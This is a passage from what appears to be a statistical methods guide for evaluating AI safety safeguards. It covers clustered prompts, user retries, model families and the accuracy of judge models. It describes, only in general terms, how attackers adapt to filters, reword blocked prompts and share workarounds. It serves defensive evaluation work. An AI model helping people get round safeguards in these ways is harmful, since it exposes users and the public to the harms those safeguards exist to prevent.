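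Correlations can be higher still when a program generates the questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Correcting for this widened a 95% interval from 1.2 points on each side to 7.5. After the correction, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was significant.

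Evaluators don't always need the correction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that whether they need it depends on how the researcher sampled and assigned the units, not just on whether the units are correlated. If the 80 templates are the only ones the company's app ever sends, and the company assigned each version separately, it has no other templates to generalise to and ordinary standard errors are enough. If the templates represent the many ways people might phrase a harmful request, the company needs the correction.

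The evaluator can average the scores within each template and analyse the 80 averages. The evaluator can also resample whole templates many times to see how much the result varies, which the free Python library *evalci* (2026) can do. This is safer than using an effective sample size in a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes as only a rough approximation.

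Both approaches need a reasonable number of templates. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time when there are only 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual large-sample intervals also fail in small evaluations with clustered questions, and that a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters does better.

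### Why the split has to follow the templates

A larger standard error doesn't help if versions of the same template are in both the training and test parts. Suppose the company assigns whole templates to conditions and the safeguard has no effect. A very dangerous template about forged prescriptions gets the safeguard by chance. In the training part, prompts about prescriptions that have the safeguard lead to a lot of harm, so the model predicts that the safeguard increases harm for prompts about prescriptions. The template's other versions are in the test part, where they also have the safeguard and are also dangerous, so the test wrongly appears to confirm this prediction.

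If the company assigns each version separately, and the safeguard really does work badly on the prescriptions template, perhaps because of one odd phrase, the model can learn this from some versions and the test can confirm it on others. The result is true of that template but may not hold for other questions about prescriptions. To test whether it does, the company has to keep all versions of each template on the same side of the split.

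Even that may not be enough if the prompts come from a few collections, each with its own style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts and measured how often they ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one. One typical classifier did so 99.7% of the time on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, but 91.2% of the time when a whole collection was held out of training. An effect ranking can likewise reflect the quirks of a collection, so an evaluator with prompts from many sources should keep each source's prompts together when splitting the data.

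Splitting by template makes the shortage of templates more obvious. A test part with a third of the 80 templates has about 27. When the ranking depends mainly on topic and language, each fifth of the ranking contains over 500 prompts but only five or six templates. An estimate based on so few templates is not strong evidence that a safeguard fails for a whole kind of request.

### A school trial with and without its schools

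Athey and Wager show how much clustering can matter when the search uses machine learning. Their simulated data covered 10,391 students in 76 schools and were based on a trial of a lesson on how intelligence can grow. The lesson's effect seemed to differ a lot between schools, mostly for reasons the recorded attributes did not explain.

An analysis that treated each school as a cluster found no clear evidence that a causal forest could predict who benefited. The best linear predictor (BLP) slope was 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.29. When the analysis ignored the schools, the same test found clear evidence that the effects varied. The variance of the predicted effects was 5.8 times as large, and the confidence interval for the average effect was about half as long.

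To check which result to believe, Athey and Wager trained forests that ignored the clusters, but tested them on schools they had not seen. The test statistic was 0.06, and it would need to be about 2 to be significant. The forests had learned which individual schools did well rather than which kinds of student or school would do well elsewhere. In one school, the forest that ignored clusters predicted effects between 0.26 and 0.36, while the clustered analysis estimated the school's average effect at about 0.20.

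A correlation of only about 0.02 between the scores of students in the same school is enough to cause this. An interval half as long implies a design effect of about 4, which corresponds to that correlation if we treat the schools as equal in size, with the average of 137 students each.

Testing the attributes that the organisers named in advance gave a clearer result than the search. The lesson appeared to help less in schools where more students believed that intelligence is fixed. The p-value was 0.003 when Athey and Wager compared the average effects of the 76 schools, but it rose to about 0.10 when they included other school attributes, so they were unsure whether this belief was responsible. Naming likely failures in advance matters even more with few clusters than with independent units.

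### Test prompts, real traffic and attackers

The theorems apply to the population the units are drawn from. If a safety team writes its own prompts, that population is roughly the prompts the team might write, and the conclusions may not carry over to the prompts users send.

A prompt set labelled as harmful can contain harmless prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages, which its creators describe as entirely adversarial. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. If a safeguard made a model refuse this question, the refusal would count as a success even though it did nothing useful.

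An evaluator with access to real traffic can sample opening messages from it and use hand-written prompts for rare, serious harms. Reweighting a prompt set to match the languages and topics in real traffic can also help, but this assumes that the safeguard has the same effect on hand-written and real prompts with the same recorded attributes. Only a trial on real traffic can check that assumption.

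Attackers are a bigger problem because they respond to the safeguard. Suppose a filter cuts the harm rate from 0.60 to 0.05 for 90% of attack prompts and has no effect on the other 10%. The average effect in the trial is −0.495. After launch, attackers notice what works and share it, until 80% of attacks are of the kind the filter misses. The average effect is then −0.11, although the filter hasn't changed and the trial's estimate was correct at the time.

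A failure that affects 10% of test prompts may soon affect most real attacks if attackers switch to the prompts that work. This is a strong reason to search for failing groups even when a safeguard does well on average. The trial's group effects stay useful for longer than its average effect, because the company can use them to recalculate the average as the mix of attacks changes. But attackers may invent a kind of prompt that was not in the trial. The company can prepare by letting red-teamers see which prompts the safeguard blocks and try again, and by running a small randomised trial continuously after launch.

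### Users who come back

Live conversations avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but many may come from the same user. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to several texts by the same person. A design effect of 1.5, for example, makes a confidence interval about 22% wider.

The formula assumes that every cluster is the same size, which is rarely true of users. Suppose 8,000 conversations come from 2,000 users and the correlation between the scores of one user's conversations is 0.1. If each user has four conversations, the design effect is 1.3. Now suppose that 1,900 users have two conversations each and 100 heavy users have 42 each. The average is still four, but the typical conversation belongs to a much heavier user. The right value for $m$ is the average cluster size as seen from a randomly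 chosen conversation:

$$\frac{1900 \times 2^2 + 100 \times 42^2}{8000} = 23.$$

The design effect is then $1 + 22 \times 0.1 = 3.2$, and the conversations are worth 2,500 independent ones instead of about 6,150.

Because heavy users have more conversations, the company also has to choose between averaging over conversations and averaging over users. Suppose the safeguard lowers the harm rate by 20 points for light users and does nothing for heavy ones. The average effect might be −9.5 points over conversations and −19 points over users. The conversation average is better for estimating how many harms the safeguard prevents, and the user average is better for judging how many people it protects. The company should choose one before it sees the results, or report both.

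Athey and Wager gave every school equal weight because they wanted conclusions about a student in a new school. The company can do the same for users by averaging the scores of each user's conversations, then averaging those averages over all users. The standard error is the standard deviation of the user averages divided by the square root of the number of users.

Anyone publishing safety results also needs to make clear what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per reply, which is closer to what a user faces.

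### When one assignment affects another outcome

Clustered standard errors allow for correlated outcomes within a cluster, but they don't correct for interference between units. The theorems assume that the outcome of unit $i$ is $Y_i = D_iY_i(1) + (1-D_i)Y_i(0)$, which depends only on that unit's own assignment. If the units are prompts, a user who tries again after a block breaks this assumption, because the first prompt's assignment affects what happens with the second.

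Suppose 1,000 users each want one harmful answer. Without the safeguard, they always get it. With the safeguard, a first attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a reworded second attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Users who fail the first time try once more and then give up. The table compares the expected results of assigning each conversation separately and assigning each user once.

| Unit of assignment | Harmful with safeguard | Harmful without safeguard | Difference in points |
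|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 140 of 725 conversations (19%) | 725 of 725 conversations (100%) | −81 |
| User | 230 of 500 users (46%) | 500 of 500 users (100%) | −54 |

If the company launches the safeguard for everyone, 46% of these users will get a harmful answer. The trial that randomises conversations does not measure this, because half of the retries land in the condition without the safeguard and because it counts attempts instead of people. The company should therefore assign each user to one condition for the whole trial and record whether that user ever got a harmful answer. This also solves the problem that a safeguard can change how many conversations people have.

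A company that has already randomised by conversation can compare only each user's first conversation, which no earlier assignment in the trial could have affected. In this example the difference would be −90 points, which is a correct estimate of the effect on first attempts but gives no information about persistence.

Assigning the safeguard by user doesn't prevent users from sharing workarounds. If a trial applies the safeguard to only 10% of users, few people have a reason to look for a workaround. After a full launch many more do, and one successful post can spread the method widely, so the trial will overstate the safeguard's lasting effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to AI trials people influencing others in their team or class, and people using an AI model that their assigned condition doesn't allow. In a safeguard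 trial, the second problem could be a blocked user who opens another account or switches to another company's chatbot.

Evaluators usually remedy this by assigning the safeguard to whole groups within which people share tips, such as schools, companies or regions. They can also protect 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others. If protected users have a higher harm rate in the 90% regions, users are probably sharing workarounds.

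### Trials that assign whole groups

Randomising whole groups rather than individuals deals with interference within groups but leaves fewer units to randomise. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Li, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials with about 3,000 people in 10, 30 or 100 clusters and compared ten machine learning methods for predicting how the treatment affected each person.

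Methods based on Bayesian trees, which sum the predictions of many small decision trees and adjust for each cluster, were the most accurate. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time in the simplest setting, but less often when effects depended on complicated combinations of attributes. Intervals from causal forests and boosting (which builds a prediction by adding many small corrections) contained the true effect too rarely even in the simplest setting, and more rarely still with only ten clusters. With up to 100 attributes, many of them irrelevant, a method that models the treatment effect separately from the outcome performed best.

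These results concern predictions for individuals, which are much harder to get right than averages for groups. Li and colleagues note that statisticians have not yet extended some doubly robust methods for such predictions to clustered data. An evaluator can still average doubly robust scores within a group, because each unit's score remains unbiased when its whole cluster shares an assignment. But the evaluator has to keep each cluster in one fold when training the predictions, and base the standard errors on clusters. A Bayesian tree method could then supply the effect ranking, and the evaluator could test that ranking on clusters not used to fit the model. Li and colleagues simulated only continuous outcomes, so an evaluator studying rare harms should first repeat the simulations with yes-or-no outcomes.

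Li and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of nurse-led care for high blood pressure in 32 health centres in Ghana. They estimated that the care lowered diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) by 1.0 unit on average, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.5 to a rise of 1.4. The predicted effects for individual patients ranged from large falls to clear rises, but many of their intervals included zero. They then fitted a decision tree to the predictions to describe who might benefit. Because the tree describes the model's predictions, the groups it finds are hypotheses to test in other health centres.

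### Few families of models

Independence is hardest to achieve when the units are model variants. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages, with ten replies sampled for each prompt in each language, or about 1.9 million replies in total. But the 61 configurations came from only 16 base models in five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Each base model was run with up to four sampling settings, which control how varied its replies are.

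Two settings of the same model cannot be counted as two independent models. The four DeepSeek configurations all gave unsafe replies between 2.9% and 3.0% of the time, so together they provide little more information than one of them.

In the study, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, although earlier work had led researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

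The 22 configurations that were least safe in English were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The researchers describe this as a trend in particular model families. In a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight Grok ones, down from 16. Seeing the pattern again makes a flaw in the first prompt set a less likely explanation, but the different mix of models suggests that which models show the pattern depends on the prompts.

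The study compares languages and does not randomise a safeguard, so it cannot show that safety training works worse in English. Grok might give even more harmful answers in English without its safety training, in which case the training could be having a larger effect in English than in Bengali. Testing this would require versions of the same models with and without safety training.

Suppose someone ran that experiment and calculated, for each of the five families, how much weaker the safeguard is in Swahili than in English. The average gap is 8 points, and the gaps vary between families with a standard deviation of 7 points. The standard error is $7/\sqrt{5} = 3.1$ points, so the average gap is 2.6 standard errors from zero. With many families, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would be significant at the 5% level. With five, the standard deviation is so uncertain that the threshold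 rises to 2.78, the value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.06, whereas a normal distribution would give 0.01. An analyst who treated 61 configurations with the same spread as independent would calculate a gap of 8.9 standard errors and be far too confident in the result.

A test based only on the random assignment faces an even stricter limit. Suppose the evaluator makes two copies of one model from each of five families and flips a coin for each pair to decide which copy gets the safety training. The five flips have 32 possible outcomes, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/32$, or 0.0625. The test cannot reach the 5% level even if the training helps in every family. With six families, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

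Five model families are too few to search for the kinds of model on which a safeguard fails, because after a split the test part would contain only one or two families. The multilingual study used a statistical model to predict whether replies would be safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, it scored 0.939 on randomly held-out data but 0.834 on families left out of its training data. A simple lookup of how often other models failed on the same prompt in the same language did better on those families, scoring 0.863.

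Errors are not fully independent across model families either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did the most accurate models, even those from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions with rough numerical estimates as answers. In most of its data sets, errors had a correlation of about 0.6 between models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In one data set, averaging 15 models would have reduced their typical bias by a factor of 3.9 if the biases had been independent, but averaging did not reduce it at all.

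Refusals may behave differently from numerical estimates. But if a prompt that gets past one model's safeguard tends to get past others, running the same 80 templates on more models is no substitute for writing more templates. The evaluator then has to account for clustering by both template and model.

Most companies can avoid the shortage of model families by asking only where the safeguard fails on the one model they ship. This requires many prompts or users, but not many models, and the result will apply only to that version. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration, which is good advice for a safeguard whose model may change within months.

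| Unit | Threat | Remedy | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Versions of one template have related scores | Split by template and base standard errors on templates | Each slice of the ranking may contain only a few templates |
| Prompts | The test set differs from real traffic, and attackers adapt | Sample real messages, let red-teamers retry, and keep a small trial running | New kinds of attack may not resemble anything in the trial |
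| Conversations | Heavy users dominate, and blocked users try again | Assign each user once and measure harm per user | Users can open other accounts or switch to other chatbots |
| Users | People share workarounds | Assign whole groups, or vary the share of protected users by region | There are few groups, and tips can spread between them |
| Model variants | Settings and versions of one model are closely related | Treat each family as a cluster and use a t-distribution | With about five families, only large and consistent differences are detectable |
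| Model variants | Different families fail on the same prompts | Allow for clustering by both prompt and model | Adding models cannot replace adding prompts |

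## Labelling errors that look like safeguard failures

The tests so far assume that the harm labels are correct. In a trial with thousands of conversations, a judge model usually supplies those labels, because people would take too long to read every reply. The judge may be less accurate for some groups or on replies that the safeguard has changed. Either problem can hide a safeguard's failure or make a working safeguard appear to fail.

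A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it labels a harmful outcome as harmful. Its specificity is the probability that it labels a harmless outcome as harmless, so its false alarm rate is one minus its specificity.

### When the errors are the same in both conditions

Suppose a group's true harm rate is $h$, and write Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful outcomes and a share $1 - \mathrm{Sp}$ of the harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is

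$$\mathrm{Se}\,h + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-h) = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,h + (1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same equation for the share of correct answers. If the errors are the same with and without the safeguard, the last term cancels when we subtract one harm rate from the other:

$$\text{measured effect} = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\times\text{true effect}.$$

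Suppose a safeguard lowers harm by 20 points in both English and Swahili, but the judge misses more harm in Swahili.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Multiplier | True effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.20 | −0.186 |
| Swahili | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.11 |

The safeguard looks much weaker in Swahili, although it works equally well in both languages. With enough data, a ranking that only separated the two languages would pass the BLP test, and CLAN would then identify Swahili as the weak group. A larger trial would only make the false difference more statistically significant. As Frauen and colleagues note, judging more examples makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

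Errors of this kind can't turn a zero effect into a positive or negative one, and they can't reverse an effect's sign unless the judge is worse than guessing. A test of whether the effect is zero therefore stays valid, though it will miss more real effects. Equivalence tests are less safe because the errors shrink the measured effect. A true effect of −0.08 in Swahili would appear as −0.044, inside a margin of 0.05, and the company could conclude that a useful safeguard has a negligible effect. To rule out a true effect of 0.05, the company would have to use a margin of 0.0275 on the measured effect.

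### When the safeguard changes the errors

A safeguard changes how replies are written, and that can change how often the judge gets them wrong. Suppose a safety prompt makes the model explain why a request is dangerous before declining it, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for instructions. It flags 2% of harmless replies without the safety prompt and 7% with it. The true harm rate is 0.20 in both conditions, and the judge catches the same share of harmful replies in both. The measured effect is then

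$$(0.07 - 0.02)\times(1 - 0.20) = +0.04.$$

The safeguard seems to increase harm by 4 points when it has no effect. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95, this false reversal is 2.1 standard errors from zero with 1,000 conversations per condition, and 4.3 with 4,000. It is as large as the reversal on medical questions in the invented example, so the company should have people read the replies to those questions before it withdraws the safety prompt.

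Labelling errors can just as easily make a useless safeguard appear to work. If harmful replies start to open with a disclaimer with the safeguard on, the judge's sensitivity might drop from 0.90 to 0.70. The measured effect would then be −0.04, even if the true harm rate were 0.20 in both conditions.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The paper also shows that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still measure different harm rates when the true rates are the same. In its example, both systems have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful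 replies and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% of the second system's harmful replies and 30% of its safe ones.

Judge errors can reverse a real difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen 2.5, and often accepted Gemma 3's wrong answers. The judges graded correctness, not harm, but a safeguard trial also compares two sets of replies that may differ in style.

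Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. In a safeguard trial, the equivalent is to report them for each group in each condition, which makes eight pairs of figures for the company's four groups.

### How well judges do across languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the study of 61 model configurations in ten languages, checked its judge more thoroughly than most. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored replies from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a safe refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two of them also labelled 300 replies, 30 in each language. One agreed with the judge on 93.2% of the replies and the other on 96.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.80 for both.

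This is good evidence that the judge works well overall, but weak evidence about any one language. In Swahili, both people agreed with the judge on all 30 replies, but the overall agreement figures imply that only about three to seven replies in a typical language were harmful. If five of the Swahili replies were harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of only 0.60 would still have caught all five about 8% of the time. Native speakers assessed the replies in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages, including Swahili, the check relied on Google Translate, which could hide the harm in a reply from the person checking it.

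*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* also compared three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 9,450 replies. Their overall agreement was 0.75 on a version of kappa for several judges, ranging from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. Switching to Claude raised the measured harm rate of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%. Switching to Gemini raised GPT-4o mini's rate by 1.3 points and lowered the rate for a version of Grok by 1.1, so the gap between the two models shrank by 2.4 points. These shifts are large relative to an effect of 2 or 3 points, though small relative to one of 20 points.

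The judges disagreed more often about the prompts with the largest safety gaps between languages. For the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language, they disagreed about 17.7% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Across the whole data set, the researchers found only a weak relationship between disagreement and the size of the gap, and they concluded that judge errors do not explain most of the gaps. But a search for failing groups picks out extreme cases, so its results will tend to contain more labelling errors than the data as a whole.

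A reply can also be safe only because the model did not understand the question. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies, and it found them in 4.0% of replies in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and about 0.6% in both Bengali and English. Excluding these replies raised each language's harm rate by less than one point, so incomprehension does not explain why Grok gave more harmful replies in English. The check would probably miss replies in which the model misread the question and confidently answered a different one. Some of the translations also made this likely. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it, and a harmless answer to that question would not show whether a safeguard works.

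Other studies also give reason to doubt judge models outside English. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found substantial differences between judge models and human experts in several of them. The largest differences were in Japanese and Telugu, so the problem is not confined to languages with little training data. UK AISI reports that two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time in a multilingual test of AI agents. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, which suggests low sensitivity.

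*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested how consistently five models judge across 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3. Labelling clear refusals may be easier than the five varied tasks it used. Few researchers have studied the question. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), found 650 papers on judge models in a large archive of language research. Of these, 33 used the judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and only four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity. The survey found that researchers often trusted these judges too much and usually relied on just one.

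### Correcting the judge with human labels

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true harm rate from the measured one. In the Swahili example, dividing the measured effect of −0.11 by 0.55 gives a true effect of −0.20. Lee and colleagues show how to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have also labelled, and how to include the uncertainty in the confidence interval. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval for a single rate is still about 10 points wide with 200 human labels, however many replies the judge labels.

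The method fails if the error rates come from replies unlike those being scored. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates, the estimates became worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. A company that checked its judge only on replies without the safeguard could make the same mistake.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe a correction that does not require stable error rates. People label a random sample of the trial's own replies, and the evaluator records the probability $q$ that each reply enters the sample. Let $\hat Y$ be the judge's label, $Y$ the human label, and $L$ equal 1 if a person labelled the reply and 0 if not. In its simplest form, the corrected outcome is

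$$\tilde Y = \hat Y + \frac{L}{q}\,(Y - \hat Y).$$

Because $L$ equals 1 with probability $q$, the average of $L/q$ is 1, and the average of $\tilde Y$ is $\hat Y + (Y - \hat Y) = Y$. This holds for every reply, so it doesn't matter if the judge makes more errors in one language or one condition. With $q = 0.1$, the possible values are:

| Judge's label | Human label | Corrected outcome |
|---|---|---|
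| Harmful | None | 1 |
| Harmless | None | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless (a false alarm) | −9 |
| Harmless | Harmful (a missed harm) | 10 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 |

On average, people read one of every ten false alarms. That one counts as −9 and the other nine count as 1 each, so the ten add up to zero, which is the correct total for ten harmless replies.

The company can then use $\tilde Y$ in place of $Y$ in the doubly robust score, and the average score in any group will still estimate the true effect in that group. It can train the effect ranking on the judge's raw labels, as long as it tests the ranking on corrected labels. The ranking may then partly reflect the judge's mistakes, but this would only reduce the test's power, as with any poor ranking.

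Values such as −9 and 10 make the estimate noisy. If the judge is wrong on a share $e$ of replies, the correction adds $e(1-q)/q$ to the variance of each outcome, or $9e$ when $q = 0.1$. The table shows the effect of this noise on the false reversal, with 1,000 conversations per condition and a judge sensitivity of 0.95.

| Source of the labels | Human labels | Average estimate | Standard error |
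|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | +4 points | 1.9 points |
| People label 10%, judge ignored | 200 | 0 | 5.7 points |
| Judge corrected with $q = 0.1$ | 200 | 0 | 3.4 points |
| Judge corrected with $q = 0.5$ | 1,000 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| People label everything | 2,000 | 0 | 1.8 points |

With 200 human labels, the corrected estimate is much more precise than one from the human labels alone, but its 95% interval still extends almost 7 points on each side. That interval is approximate because it depends on only about nine replies where the person and the judge disagreed.

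When harm is rare, using a mediocre judge can make estimates noisier. The simple correction beats ignoring the judge only if the judge's error rate is below $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.04 this threshold is 3.8%, so a judge with 5% false alarms would add more noise than it removed. Egami and colleagues avoid this by replacing the judge's raw label with a prediction of the human label. The prediction uses the judge's label and the reply's other attributes, and is trained on human labels from other folds. If people confirm only 40% of the judge's alarms in some group, an alarm there counts as about 0.4 instead of 1.

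Egami and colleagues tried the method on 17 sets of texts that people had already labelled. On one about misinformation, the model's labels were 78% accurate, and 95% intervals based on them contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Correcting the estimates with 100 human labels raised this to 96%. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone, so adding the model's labels reduced the error about as much as 35 more human labels would have.

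### Where to spend the human labels

The probability $q$ can differ between replies and depend on anything the evaluator knows before people start labelling. The company can therefore run the judge on the whole trial, see which groups seem unprotected, and have people label half the replies in those groups and 5% of the rest. People should also label more replies in groups where the judge is likely to be weak, such as Swahili conversations, even if the results there look good.

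People need to label replies from both conditions. Suppose the safeguard has no effect in Swahili, the true harm rate is 0.20, and the judge has the sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.95 from the first example. The measured harm rate is then 0.16 in both conditions. If people correct only the replies with the safeguard, that rate rises to 0.20 while the other stays at 0.16, and the correction makes the safeguard appear to increase harm by 4 percentage points.

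People also need to check some of the replies that the judge labelled harmless. Checking only the flagged replies removes false alarms but leaves every missed harm in place, because $q$ is zero for replies labelled harmless.

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, and Egami and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to mistakes in them. Labellers may judge replies more leniently if they know the safeguard was on, so the company should hide this from them, as Modarressi and colleagues do. Hiding it won't work perfectly if the safeguard's refusals have a recognisable style. Swahili speakers should label the Swahili replies, because people who read a machine translation will miss any harm that the translation loses.
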